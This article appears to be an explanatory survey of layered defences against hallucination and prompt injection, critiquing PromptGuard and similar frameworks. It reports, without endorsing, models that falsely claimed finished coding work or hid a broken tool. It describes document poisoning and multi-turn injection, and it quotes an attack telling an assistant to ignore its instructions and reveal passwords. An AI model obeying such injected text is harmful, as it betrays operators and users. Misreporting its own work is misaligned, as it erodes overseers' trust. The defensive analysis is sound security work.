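# Layered systems that detect and correct both hallucinations and prompt injection in deployed language models

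## Fabricated answers, manipulated answers and the checks that look for them

A large language model writes text piece by piece, each piece a likely continuation of what came before. Companies use these models to answer customers, search documents and operate software. Hallucination and prompt injection are two of the many causes of wrong answers in deployed models, and each has become a separate field of research. In a hallucination, the model produces false or unsupported text without anyone trying to make it do so. In a prompt injection, someone puts text in the model's input to steer it. Most defences address one problem or the other, but a smaller number of systems try to catch both by putting several checks around one model. Some checks inspect the input, others inspect the output, and others rewrite answers that fail a check.

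An imaginary online shop gives refunds within 30 days and runs a customer-service assistant that answers from the shop's own documents. A customer asks how long she has to return a kettle. On Monday, the search step misses the returns policy and finds only a page about delivery times, so the model makes up an answer of "60 days", a period many other shops offer. By Tuesday, somebody has added a fake returns policy to the document store that gives the period as 60 days. The search step finds it and the model repeats it. The customer gets the same wrong answer on both days, but the two cases differ in almost every other way, including which checks could catch the error.

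### Definitions

Researchers use the word hallucination for two different faults. Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, separates factuality, which is whether a statement is correct, from faithfulness, which is whether it sticks to the material the model was given. If an article reports that the US drug regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, a summary stating that the regulator rejected it is unfaithful, and a reader needs only the article to see that. The two faults often occur together, but either can occur alone. If the assistant had guessed "30 days" on Monday, when it had only a delivery page, its answer would have been true but unsupported. Tuesday's answer was faithful to the document but false.

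For a defender, the useful definition of hallucination covers both faults, provided no attacker contributed to them. Cossio uses the term more loosely and lists adversarial attacks among the causes of hallucination. Under that definition, Tuesday's answer might also count as a hallucination, and it would be hard even to ask which check catches which failure.

Prompt injection means placing text in a model's input to make it follow someone else's instructions. It is direct if the user types the text, and indirect if the text is in material the model reads, such as a web page, an email or a file. NIST, the US standards agency, also calls the indirect kind "agent hijacking", where an agent is a model that can use tools to act as well as talk. Indirect attacks have tended to work better. In a 2025 contest run by the security company Gray Swan, nearly 2,000 people attacked 22 models. Indirect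 injections succeeded 27.1% of the time and direct ones 5.7%, according to The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test*. Those models are old now, but attackers still use both routes.

The shop's assistant uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system fetches documents relevant to a question and the model answers from them. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides the process into stages, starting with the raw sources. An indexing step cuts these into passages and stores each one as an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A retrieval step picks the passages that best fit the question, an assembly step puts them into the model's prompt, the model writes an answer, and the system delivers it. A poisoned document is one that somebody has planted or altered among the raw sources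 so that the system repeats a falsehood or follows an instruction. The attacker doesn't alter the model and doesn't need to send it any messages.

Some poisoned documents contain instructions to the model. Others, like the shop's forged policy, contain only a false statement, so a detector that looks for instructions misses them. Such a document must rank high in the search for the question and lead the model to the wrong answer. Xu and colleagues name PoisonedRAG as an attack designed to do both. They also list attacks that aim to make the system refuse legitimate questions, and a defence that refuses too easily causes some of the same refusals.

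The same survey gives a rough idea of where research has gone. Of 64 works that mainly concern attacks, 42 begin by planting material before retrieval, while only 4 of the 56 that mainly concern defences begin by guarding the document store. Most of the other defences act later, on the retrieved passages or on the model's use of them. These often assume that poisoned text will look anomalous, as Xu and colleagues point out, but a well-written forgery does not.

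### Causes

Models hallucinate because training rewards them for predicting how text continues, and a false sentence can continue a text as naturally as a true one. For example, "You may return goods within 60 days" is fluent and describes a common policy, so a model may write it about a shop with a different limit. Most systems also sample from a range of likely continuations instead of always choosing the most likely one, so an assistant can give the right return period nine times and the wrong one the tenth.

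There is also a mathematical argument that no model can be free of the problem. Cossio sets it out, following a paper called *Hallucination is Inevitable*. Let f(s) be the one correct output for an input string s, and let h[i] be a model after stage i of its training. The model hallucinates with respect to f if at every stage there is some input that it gets wrong:

∀i ∃s such that h[i](s) ≠ f(s)

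The proof then constructs f by listing every training state of every model in some family that a computer could enumerate, alongside the possible inputs. For the first input, it chooses a correct answer that differs from the first state's output, for the second input, one that differs from the second state's output, and so on. Every state therefore gets at least one input wrong, and a stronger version of the construction makes each state wrong on infinitely many inputs. Cossio concludes that models cannot eliminate their own hallucinations and need outside aids such as retrieval, guardrails and human control.

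The conclusion is reasonable, but the theorem supports it less than it seems to. The theorem proves that some truth exists on which a given model fails, but not how often the model fails. The proof constructs that truth specifically to make the models fail, whereas a shop's refund period is an ordinary fact. The definition also counts "I don't know" as a hallucination, because it differs from f(s). A checking program is computable too, so the same diagonal argument applies to it. An outside check can add information, in this case the shop's actual policy, and that is a better reason to have one than the theorem.

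Injection, by contrast, is possible because the operator's instructions, the customer's question and the retrieved passages all reach the model as one run of text. Conventional software can keep commands and data apart. A well-built database, for example, treats a customer's name as a name, whatever characters it contains. In a language model, only training separates text to obey from text to read, and training does not cover every case an attacker can think up.

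### An error rate and an opponent

For someone building defences, the causes of hallucination and prompt injection matter less than how predictable each one is. If an assistant invents answers to 2 questions in 100 this month, it will do about the same next month, provided that the model, the documents and the mix of questions stay the same. Its operator can therefore measure the rate on a sample and plan around it. An attacker searches for an input that defeats the defence and can reuse it once found, so the average success rate of last month's attacks is a poor guide to future ones.

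Prompt injection succeeds more often when an attacker can retry. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures from a late 2025 Gray Swan benchmark, in which a single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time, ten attempts 33.6%, and 100 attempts 63%. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, at least one would succeed in about 38% of cases after ten attempts (1 − 0.953¹⁰) and about 99% after 100. The measured rate is close to this at ten attempts but well below it at 100, presumably because some test scenarios resist nearly every attack while others fail early. This is somewhat reassuring for defenders whose applications resemble the resistant scenarios.

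Whether an injection succeeds depends at least as much on the setting as on the attacker's persistence. According to VentureBeat's report on Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (the developer's account of the model's safety tests), injections in a constrained coding environment failed in all 200 attempts. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate rose to 78.6% by the 200th attempt, or 57.1% with extra safeguards.

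Attackers can also spread an attack over several turns. Cisco, which sells security products, tested 15 models from five vendors with both single messages and longer exchanges. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* reports that the success rate rose from 2.7% to 24.7% against GPT-5.4 in the longer exchanges, and from 3.6% to 16.2% against Opus 4.6. It fell for three Amazon models, including Nova Micro, where it dropped from 64.9% to 30.9%. Cisco's tests also covered requests for content such as hate speech, which many researchers would call jailbreaking (getting a model to break its own safety rules) and would keep separate from injection. With that reservation, the researchers' conclusion that "the security perimeter has to move outside the model" if no model withstands a persistent attacker is the basic argument for layered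 systems.

An adaptive attacker, one who knows the defence and adjusts to it, can still probe a filter as patiently as they would probe a model. For this reason, Zou argues in *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk drawing on Gray Swan's contests, that benchmarks with fixed attacks create a false sense of security. The criticism applies to layered systems as much as to bare models, since a filter that stops every attack in a published collection may still fail against an attacker who adapts to it.

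The contrast has exceptions on both sides. A new model version or product line can suddenly shift a hallucination rate, and some deployments give an attacker few ways in. For example, if only two employees can edit the shop's document store, a forger needs a password or the help of one of them.

### Where the four checks act

An input filter checks text before the main model answers and blocks or cleans whatever resembles an attack. The filter can be a set of rules or a classifier, which is a model trained to sort texts into categories. Rules match known phrasings and need almost no compute. Classifiers also catch variations on the examples in their training data. In a RAG system, the retrieved passages need screening too, because indirect injections arrive in them. The customer's question about the kettle is harmless on both days, so a filter that checks only the question would find nothing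 to block.

Risk scoring by meaning usually runs at the same point as a simple filter or just after it, but produces a number instead of a yes or no. One common method turns the text into an embedding and measures how close it is to known attacks, so a reworded attack can score high even if it shares no phrases with them. The operator then sets thresholds, perhaps blocking text that scores above one, passing text that scores below another, and sending the rest for a closer look. Some designs also score the draft answer or the model's own uncertainty, which they measure using entropy, or how widely the model's probabilities are spread.

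A fact-consistency check compares the claims in a draft answer with given texts. Many systems use a classifier that estimates entailment, meaning whether one text must be true if another is. Others use a critic model, a second language model that evaluates the first one's answer. On Monday such a check would reject "60 days", since nothing on a page about delivery times supports it. On Tuesday the forged page entails the answer, so the check passes it, probably with high confidence. The check can be no more reliable than the texts it uses, and the forger has changed those texts. Comparing the answer with a second collection that outsiders cannot edit would expose the forgery, but someone would have to maintain that collection.

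Regeneration is the last step, after a check has failed. The system produces a new answer or rewrites the old one, and may decline to answer if repeated tries do no better. Regeneration doesn't detect problems, so its value depends on the check that triggers it and on the material available to the second attempt. In Monday's case, a fresh search might find the real policy. In Tuesday's case, a second attempt from the same passages will probably give 60 days again unless the system first removes the forged page. Each attempt also requires another run of the model, which keeps the customer waiting.

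### How to score a check

Suppose the shop tries out an input filter on 100 messages. Twenty carry an injected instruction and 80 are ordinary questions.

| | Filter blocks | Filter passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injected instruction | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Harmless question | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 24 | 76 | 100 |

Precision is the share of flagged items that are bad, here 16 of 24, or 67%. Recall is the share of bad items that the filter flags, here 16 of 20, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that the filter wrongly flags, here 8 of 80, or 10%. This rate is easily confused with the share of flagged items that are harmless, which is 8 of 24, or a third. Precision would be lower if attacks made up less than a fifth of the messages, as they do in most real traffic.

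F1 is the harmonic mean of precision P and recall R, 2PR/(P + R), here 0.73. It is closer to the smaller of the two, so a crude filter can't score well by maximising only one. A filter that blocked all 100 messages would have a recall of 100%, a precision of 20% and an F1 of 0.33. F1 doesn't count the 72 harmless messages that the filter correctly let through, so it is a weak guide to how much the filter annoys people.

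The refusal rate is the share of inputs that the system declines to answer. If every blocked message gets a refusal and the model itself refuses nothing, it is 24%. The attack success rate is the share of all attacks that succeed. If the model obeys 2 of the 4 injected instructions that get past the filter, 2 of the 20 attacks have succeeded and the rate is 10%. For the same results, a tester who counts only the attacks that reached the model would report 50%, and one who treats every attack that passes the filter as a success would report 20%. A filter that blocks everything has an attack success rate of zero but a refusal rate of 100%, so neither rate is informative without the other.

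The same arithmetic works for hallucination, with fabricated answers in the first row and sound answers in the second, but the hallucination rate also depends on which questions are counted in the denominator. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, answers 30 wrongly and declines 10. Its hallucination rate is 30% of all questions, or 75% of the questions it did not get right, and test designers can defend either choice.

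### Current rates

Several prompt injection figures from the second half of 2026 measure the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds. Two come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026). Another is in The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, which reports on Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5. The rest come from Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker, a set of 17 independent benchmarks, as reported in iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*.

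| Model | Developer | Attack success rate | Test | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% | Gray Swan benchmark | The Decoder |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 2.3% | Frontier Hazard Tracker | iAfrica |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 2.5% | Frontier Hazard Tracker | iAfrica |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 8.5% | Gray Swan benchmark | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 27.0% | Gray Swan benchmark | OpenAI |
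| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 64.7% | Frontier Hazard Tracker | Fakti.bg |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Nvidia | 94.3% | Frontier Hazard Tracker | iAfrica |

The order of the top few rows should not carry much weight. OpenAI's result is for a version of Astra with safeguards enabled, tested against 1,810 attacks selected from contests in the first half of 2026, and the tracker may not have used the same attacks. Developers were even harder to compare in mid-2026, when VentureBeat reviewed their safety documents and found that Anthropic used a Gray Swan benchmark and its own browser tests, while OpenAI relied on an internal test of connected services. OpenAI has since retired that test because recent models reached nearly the maximum score. The gap between the top and bottom of the table, from 2% to 94%, is too large to be explained by any plausible difference in attack sets. A company that runs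 one of the weaker models on its own machines depends almost entirely on the checks it puts around the model.

Definitions of a successful attack also vary. In one of its contests, Gray Swan counted an attack only if the agent both performed the harmful action and hid it from the user. By that standard, 464 participants succeeded 8,648 times in more than 272,000 attempts, or about 3%. The rate against Claude Opus 4.5 was 0.5%, roughly a ninth of its single-attempt rate on the benchmark of strong attacks. The contest average includes weak attempts that the benchmark leaves out.

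The gap between a company's internal tests and an outside benchmark can also be large. OpenAI's automated attacker failed against GPT-6 Astra on 99.79% of queries in indirect attacks, up from 96.23%, and on 99.99% in direct ones. If 0.21% of indirect queries succeed, the chance of at least one success in 15 independent attempts would be about 3%, well below the 8.5% in the table. The rest of the difference presumably comes from the attacks themselves, and Astra's training included an automated attacker from the same line as the one in the internal test. In Anthropic's browser test of Opus 5, no attack succeeded in 129 scenarios. That result is impressive, but it too may not hold against attacks that nobody has tried yet.

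The public evidence on hallucination is thinner. OpenAI tests its models on anonymised ChatGPT conversations that users had flagged for factual errors, and counts both answers with any error and answers that repeat the flagged error. Astra makes "substantially fewer" errors than GPT-5.6 Sol, with the largest gains at the fastest, least deliberate settings. Because the conversations were selected for earlier models' mistakes, OpenAI warns against treating the error rates as those of everyday use. In a related test with a broken search tool, Sol failed to report the fault about ten times as often as Astra. In another, which used coding tasks chosen to elicit false reports of finished work, Sol misrepresented what it had done about four times as often. These are large improvements between two models released within months of each other, but a shop could not use these relative figures to estimate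 how many wrong refund periods to expect in a thousand conversations.

The injection figures wouldn't help it much with Tuesday's forgery either. Gray Swan's benchmark for Astra tests whether agents steal or destroy data, compromise a system or move money without permission. An assistant that reads a forged returns policy and quotes its 60-day return window would pass, because it has done none of these things.

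## PromptGuard, a four-layer pipeline around a chat model

PromptGuard is mainly a defence against prompt injection, but its third layer also looks for answers that the model got wrong by itself. Alzahrani (2026), in *PromptGuard a structured framework for injection resilient language models*, describes four layers that an operator can put around a chat model without retraining it. A filter checks the user's message, a message format separates the operator's text from the user's, a second language model checks the answer, and a final step rewrites it. (Meta's Prompt Guard is a different product, a classifier that does only the first of these jobs.)

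Alzahrani assumes an attacker who controls the entire user message and may know the system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions to the model. The attacker cannot alter the model, its tools or its retrieval system. Alzahrani's list of attacks includes instructions hidden in documents, but none of the four layers checks whether a document is genuine. The design therefore does not protect against a forgery like the online shop's fake returns policy.

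Suppose the shop installs PromptGuard anyway. One customer asks how long she has to return a kettle. Someone else sends Alzahrani's example of a hostile message, which tells the assistant to ignore its instructions, act as an administrator's tool and reveal the stored passwords.

### The input filter

The system first cleans up both messages. It standardises spacing and capitalisation, replaces characters that attackers use to disguise words, and shortens or rejects messages too long for the model. It also rejects suspicious syntax, such as code-style comments, and compares each message's embedding with those of known attacks.

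The filter itself has two parts. A set of pattern rules, R, looks for phrases that are common in attacks, which Alzahrani drew from 10,000 samples in a collection called InjectBench. The other part, C, is a classifier made from a small version of BERT, a language model that is better suited to sorting texts than to writing them. Alzahrani trained it further on labelled examples. For a user message u, the filter's decision is

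F(u) = R(u) ∨ C(u)

where ∨ means "or", so the filter blocks the message if either part flags it. The demand for passwords contains a phrase on the rule list, and the classifier would probably flag it too, since it gave a similar message a score of 0.93. The main model never receives it. The kettle question matches no rule and looks nothing like an attack, so it passes.

Alzahrani tested the filter on a public collection of about 7,000 prompts from the website Kaggle.

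| Filter | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Classifier only | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Both | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.91 |

The combined filter missed 6.8% of attacks, mostly those spread over several messages or with no stated purpose. It flagged 4.2% of harmless messages, including a programmer's request to "override" a variable in a script.

Oddly, the combination has higher precision than either of its parts, as well as higher recall, even though an "or" rule keeps every false alarm that either part raises. According to the table, for every 100 attacks, the classifier alone catches 88 and raises about 17 false alarms, while the combination catches 93 and raises about 11. With the formula as printed, the combination would raise at least 17. A second test, on 1,000 prompts from InjectBench, has the same problem, with about 16 false alarms per 100 attacks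 for the rules alone and about 8 for the combination. The classifier may have had a stricter cut-off when combined with the rules, or the figures may come from different runs. An operator who builds the filter from the formula should expect more false alarms than Alzahrani reports.

### Harmless messages that look hostile

Filters of both kinds tend to flag harmless messages about security. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) tested a simple rule-based filter and seven trained ones on ordinary prompts and on 1,472 harmless prompts about topics such as system prompts and software vulnerabilities. On the ordinary prompts, the rules caught only 3.5% of attacks and flagged nothing harmless, but they flagged 22.9% of the harmless security prompts. These rules were deliberately basic, and PromptGuard's catch far more attacks in Alzahrani's test. But any list of phrases has this weakness, because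 a question about an attack often contains the same words as the attack.

Trained classifiers did well on ordinary prompts but badly on difficult ones. The best, a version of DeBERTa (a relative of BERT), had an F1 of 0.988 but still flagged 31% of the 872 security-related prompts that Shire and Kim took from public collections. *InjecGuard* (2024) had already identified a likely cause, which is that classifiers learn to label a prompt an attack because it contains words such as "ignore".

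Raising the classifier's threshold doesn't solve this, because many of its false alarms have high scores. In one training run, 32% of the harmless security prompts scored at least 0.9. Shire and Kim also added 419 harmless examples with security language to the training data. False alarms fell from 48% to 0.1% on prompts written in a similar style, but only from 31.4% to 31.0% on prompts from public collections. Training a filter on invented examples may therefore reduce false alarms only on prompts that resemble them.

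Some newer models raise fewer false alarms. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports tests of general safety classifiers on harmless prompts that contain one, two or three trigger words typical of attacks. LLaDA-Guard flagged none of them. Qwen3Guard flagged none with one trigger word and 3.5% with three, while Granite's rate rose from 1.8% to 10.6%. However, a classifier can also avoid false alarms by rarely flagging anything. Two general safety classifiers in Shire and Kim's tests flagged only 15% and 18% of the harmless security prompts but caught fewer than half of the injections.

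Most of the shop's customers never mention system prompts, so its false positive rate would be far below 31%. Shire and Kim chose their prompts to expose the problem, not to estimate how often it occurs in practice. False positives would be a bigger concern for a software company's help desk, whose customers are more likely to mention system prompts.

Published scores may also overstate how well a filter will catch attacks in use. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) compares the usual kind of test, in which training and test prompts come from the same collections, with one that holds back a whole collection for testing. AUC, roughly the chance that a classifier ranks a random attack above a random harmless prompt, was 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points higher on the usual test. Alzahrani used the Kaggle collection for both training and testing, so the F1 of 0.91 is probably inflated in the same way.

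### Separating the operator's text from the user's

Once the kettle question has passed the filter, PromptGuard packs it into a structured message. The shop's instructions go in a field with the role "system", and the customer's question goes in one with the role "user". Developers train chat models to give some roles more authority than others. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) ranks the system prompt highest, followed by the user, the conversation history and the output of tools. If a hostile message gets past the filter, its label should mark it as user input, which has no authority to change the shop's rules.

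Alzahrani compared this format with flat prompts, which run the system's and the user's text together, using attacks from a Microsoft collection called PromptBench.

| Model | Attack success, flat prompt | Attack success, separate roles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 29.3% | 16.1% | 45% |
| Claude 3 | 31.5% | 18.9% | 40% |
| LLaMA 2 | 36.2% | 22.4% | 38% |

These are large reductions for a change that needs no training and hardly any computing power. Most operators will not see them because they already have the benefit. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) explains that modern chat interfaces routinely label messages by role. A flat prompt is therefore an unusually weak baseline for a chat model. The models are also several generations old, and newer ones have had more training in which role to obey.

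The case for the method is stronger with retrieved documents. According to *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025), traditional RAG systems often join the system prompt and the retrieved text without clear separation. But PromptGuard's format has only two roles, system and user, and neither is meant for documents. The shop would have to put its retrieved pages in the system field, where a planted instruction would have the operator's authority, or in the user field, where it would have the customer's.

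Even with separate roles, about one attack in six succeeded against GPT-4. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes role labels as useful engineering but not a hard security boundary. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) suggests that labels can fail when text sounds as if it came from a more privileged role, because the model can give that text some of the role's authority regardless of its label.

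### The critic model

The main model now drafts an answer to the kettle question. Before the customer sees it, a critic model receives the system prompt, her question and the draft. Alzahrani used GPT-4-turbo for this. The critic decides whether the draft O carries out the task T that the system prompt sets:

G(O, T) = 0 if O fulfils T, and 1 if it does not

An answer passes only if its embedding has a cosine similarity of at least 0.78 with the task's embedding and it breaks none of the rules on a checklist, which covers problems such as unsafe disclosures and reversed roles. Cosine similarity measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction, and is near 1 for texts with similar meanings. The critic also checks tone, so it can flag a factually correct answer that gives medical orders instead of information.

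If the hostile message had got this far and the model had complied, the critic would have had a good chance of detecting the problem. An answer full of passwords plainly breaks the shop's instructions, and the critic needs no outside knowledge to recognize that.

A made-up refund period is harder to catch. If the model answers "60 days", as in Monday's case, the critic has no returns policy to check that against. It can rely only on what it learned in training, so it will probably pass such a plausible draft. The critic does receive the system prompt, so it could check the draft against any facts the operator had written there. A shop could include its refund period, but not its whole catalogue.

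The similarity score can't make up for the missing source. "You have 30 days" and "You have 60 days" are about the same thing, so their embeddings are close together and about equally close to the task. *The Semantic Illusion* (2025) reports that embedding methods are bad at separating plausible falsehoods from faithful answers. Their false positive rate was 0% on synthetic hallucinations, but 100% on a benchmark of real ones from ChatGPT and 88% on another benchmark with answers from GPT-4 and other models. The study recommends checks that reason about the content instead. PromptGuard's critic can do that when it reads the draft, so on factual questions PromptGuard has to rely almost entirely on the critic's judgement.

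Alzahrani tested the critic on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. Its accuracy was 87.2%, with a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.85, so it missed about 15% of the bad answers. On a second set, of attacks on AI agents, its accuracy was 85.6%. These are respectable results, but TruthfulQA suits a critic that works from memory. The misconceptions are well known and the questions have been public since 2021, so GPT-4-turbo may have seen them in training, which is less likely for a fact like the shop's refund period.

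Alzahrani also compares the precision of the critic with that of the input filter on four kinds of failure.

| Failure | Filter | Critic |
|---|---|---|
| Direct injection | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Indirect suggestion | 0.64 | 0.88 |
| Role impersonation | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Hallucinated completion | 0.59 | 0.87 |

The last row is the main evidence that PromptGuard catches hallucinations, but it is weaker than it looks. The filter runs before the model writes its answer, so at best it can pick out questions that tend to provoke hallucinations. The gain of 0.28 is mostly because the critic has access to the answer. The comparison also leaves out recall, so a critic that flagged only the most obvious fabrications could have scored just as well.

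Alzahrani proposes using several different models as the critic to make it more reliable, but this may not improve detection. *CourtGuard* (2025) describes a system in which several model instances jointly decide whether a prompt is an attack. The system raised fewer false alarms than a single model judge but was generally worse at detecting injections. Using several critics also wouldn't help verify the shop's refund period if none of them had the policy.

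Alzahrani also describes the threshold inconsistently. By the definition, an answer passes if its similarity is at least 0.78, so a higher threshold should reject more answers, both good and bad, and a lower one should let more through. Alzahrani reports the reverse, with too many false positives below 0.7 and missed deviations above 0.85. That pattern would make sense for the earlier comparison with known attacks, where high similarity counts against a message, but the passage is explicitly about checking answers. The definition and the reported results therefore imply opposite ways to adjust the critic.

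### Rewriting the answer

The fourth layer, which Alzahrani calls adaptive response refinement, makes answers more cautious. It looks for directive phrases such as "you should" or "must", and for advice in sensitive fields such as medicine, law and finance. It then substitutes neutral wording or adds a disclaimer. If the rewritten version's cosine similarity to the answer that the critic checked is below 0.85, the system tries again. In the tests, this layer rewrote 14% of answers.

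Alzahrani gives two accounts of what happens when an answer fails the critic's check. In one, the system discards the answer, and in the other, a worked example with a customer-service bot, it sends the answer on for rewriting. If the critic did flag "60 days" in the answer to the customer with the kettle, discarding the answer would at least spare her false information. Rewriting might instead give her "Returns are generally possible within 60 days, but please check the terms", which is more cautious but still wrong.

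This layer can't correct the figure because, like the critic, it has no returns policy to check it against. The similarity rule would allow the correction, since changing 60 to 30 would hardly move the embedding, but it would also allow a rewrite that turned a correct 30 into 60. Other systems use regeneration to correct facts, but PromptGuard uses it to edit tone.

Rewriting can still prevent harm. In one of Alzahrani's examples, the model tells a patient to double a dose of medication, and the rewrite says that only a qualified healthcare provider can advise on dosage. The rewrite is safer for the patient, but it differs so much from the original that it might well fail the 0.85 test.

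### The pipeline as a whole

In an end-to-end test on attacks that were new to the system, running all four layers reduced attack success from 28.1% to 4.5%, a relative reduction of 84%. Yet Alzahrani's headline figure is 67%. That figure may come from a different test, but no pair of rates in the text produces it. Alzahrani also doesn't say how many attacks the end-to-end test contained, so readers can't tell how precise the 4.5% is.

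The comparison with earlier defences is no more reliable. StruQ, which also separates instructions from data, reduces attack success by about 42% in one table and about 58% in another. PromptGuard does better in both, but its 9-point lead in the second table is smaller than the 16-point gap between the two StruQ figures.

PromptGuard did less well in conversations. Alzahrani simulated attacks that gradually changed the subject over several turns or built on the model's earlier answers. These succeeded 14.3% of the time on average, about three times the rate in the end-to-end test, partly because the filter checks one message at a time and each message in such an attack can seem harmless. Alzahrani gives no figure for the same conversations without PromptGuard, so it is unclear how much the layers helped. The article also reports that 85.7% of answers stayed on task, but this is just 100%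 minus the attack success rate. All of these attacks were synthetic dialogues, and none were adapted to PromptGuard's defences.

Alzahrani reports that the four layers add only 7.2% to the delay, which is hard to reconcile with the design. The critic can't start until the main model has finished, so every answer needs a second call to a large model. That call is short because the critic's verdict is a single digit. But if rewriting an answer takes as long as writing it, rewriting 14% of answers alone adds about 14% to the average. Blocked messages might explain the low figure, since they never reach the main model and so lower the average in a test full of attacks. They wouldn't shorten the wait for the customer with the kettle, whose question goes through every layer. She would also see nothing until the critic had finished, whereas many chat assistants show answers as the model writes them.

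### Two other layered defences

Other researchers have built layered defences against injection from similar parts. Prakash, Lind and De La Cruz, in *Hybrid Real-time Framework for Detecting Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks*, published in February 2026, use three layers. The first applies weighted rules. The second combines a classifier's score with the message's similarity to known attacks, and the third compares the model's behaviour with what the operator would expect. Each layer produces a score s, and the system also calculates an overall risk:

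R = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₃s₃

The weights w add up to 1. The system blocks a message if any single score exceeds its own threshold or if R exceeds an overall threshold, and it sends borderline cases for closer examination. Several moderate scores can therefore add up to a block, whereas PromptGuard's "or" rule requires at least one part of the filter to flag the message on its own.

PromptGuard's reported accuracy is 0.974, with a precision of 1.000 and a recall of 0.950, but the test had only 116 prompts, 60 hostile and 56 harmless. The system caught 57 of the attacks and flagged none of the harmless prompts. A filter with a true false positive rate of 5% would still have about a 6% chance of flagging none of the 56 harmless prompts, so the perfect precision is weak evidence of how the system would perform in a service that handles thousands of messages a day.

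The results also do not show that layering helped. They cover only the first two layers and are identical to those of the classifier alone after its last round of training, apparently on the same data. Adding the third layer caught no more attacks and introduced one false alarm. Logistic regression, a much simpler method, had an accuracy of 0.966 and caught only one fewer attack than the full system.

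The third layer might do better on other attacks. Prakash and colleagues used a collection that *Confidently Wrong* (2026) describes as direct injections in standalone prompts. It contains no poisoned documents or agents with tools, where watching the model's behaviour should be most useful. The test also lacks the "adaptive" attacks mentioned in the title. Prakash and colleagues do warn that a supervising model may miss disinformation that depends on the retrieved sources, because it would have to verify those sources first. PromptGuard's critic shares this weakness.

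*A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that focuses more on documents than PromptGuard does. Its first layer filters the user's message much as PromptGuard does. The second fills the gap in PromptGuard's two-role format by labeling each piece of text as the operator's, retrieved or the user's, and tells the model that retrieved text may inform an answer but never override the operator. It also scans each retrieved passage for instructions. The third layer checks the output for leaks, harmful content and departures from the assistant's normal manner. However, the scan would miss the shop's forged policy, which contains no commands, and no layer compares the answer with its sources.

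PromptGuard cut the average attack success rate across GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Mistral 7B from 71.4% to 11.3%. Ahmed and colleagues describe this as an evaluation on 5,080 samples, but most of those were for training. The test used 284 attacks and 224 harmless queries. They made many of the attacks by paraphrasing others, and they do not mention keeping all paraphrases of an attack in the same set, either training or test. If they did not, the filter was trained on paraphrases of test attacks.

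The scoring also favours the defence. The output layer blocks an answer if Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier, rates it as harmful, or if its similarity to the system prompt reaches 0.85. Ahmed and colleagues used the same classifier and the same 0.85 limit to decide whether an attack had produced harmful content or leaked the prompt. If the output layer misses an attack, the scorer will therefore usually miss it too and count it as a failure. Only attacks that tried to make the model abandon its instructions had a separate judge. A human annotator agreed closely with the automatic scores on 100 samples, but it is unclear how many of those samples came from the defended system.

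PromptGuard reports a false positive rate of 4.8% for the full framework, against 5.1% for the first layer alone. This contradicts the paper's own definition, which counts a harmless query as a false positive if any layer blocks or alters it, so adding layers cannot lower the rate. The paper attributes the drop to the second layer keeping injections away from the third, but that cannot explain it because harmless queries contain no injections.

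Together, PromptGuard's layers reduced attack success by 60.1 points, less than the 79.6-point sum of their separate reductions (27.2, 19.6 and 32.8), although the paper says that the combined effect exceeds the sum. A fairer test is whether the layers did better together than they would if they worked independently. Alone, they left 62%, 73% and 54% of the original attack success in place, and multiplying the original rate by all three shares gives an expected rate of about 17%. The measured rate was lower, at 11.3%, so the layers do seem to complement each other, provided that the scoring is sound.

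Larger tests tend to give less flattering results. Rao, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Jailbreak Mitigation Using Semantic Linear Classification in a Multi-Staged Pipeline*, collected 30,937 prompts and held back more than 2,000 for testing. Their main filter was 93.4% accurate. They treat "harmless" as the positive class, so their recall of 0.87 means that the filter let 87% of harmless prompts through and blocked the other 13%. It stopped 96.5% of attacks, so a reader who mistook the recall for the share of attacks caught would underrate the filter's security and overlook how often it blocked harmless prompts.

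| Work | Test prompts | Hostile share | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prakash and colleagues | 116 | 52% | Accuracy 97.4% |
| Ahmed and colleagues | 508 | 56% | Attack success 11.3%, down from 71.4% |
| Rao and colleagues | Over 2,000 | About 67% | Accuracy 93.4% |
| Shire and Kim | 3,918 | 53% | F1 0.988 |

More than half of the prompts in each of these tests were hostile, a far higher share than in a shop's normal traffic. If one message in a thousand is an attack, a shop with no filter has an accuracy of 99.9%. Shire and Kim calculate that at this rate only 7% of their best classifier's alarms would be genuine. With the error rates that Alzahrani reports, about 2% of the alarms from PromptGuard's filter would be genuine, so it would block roughly 45 customers for every attacker it blocked.

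## Reviewer agents that rewrite the answer

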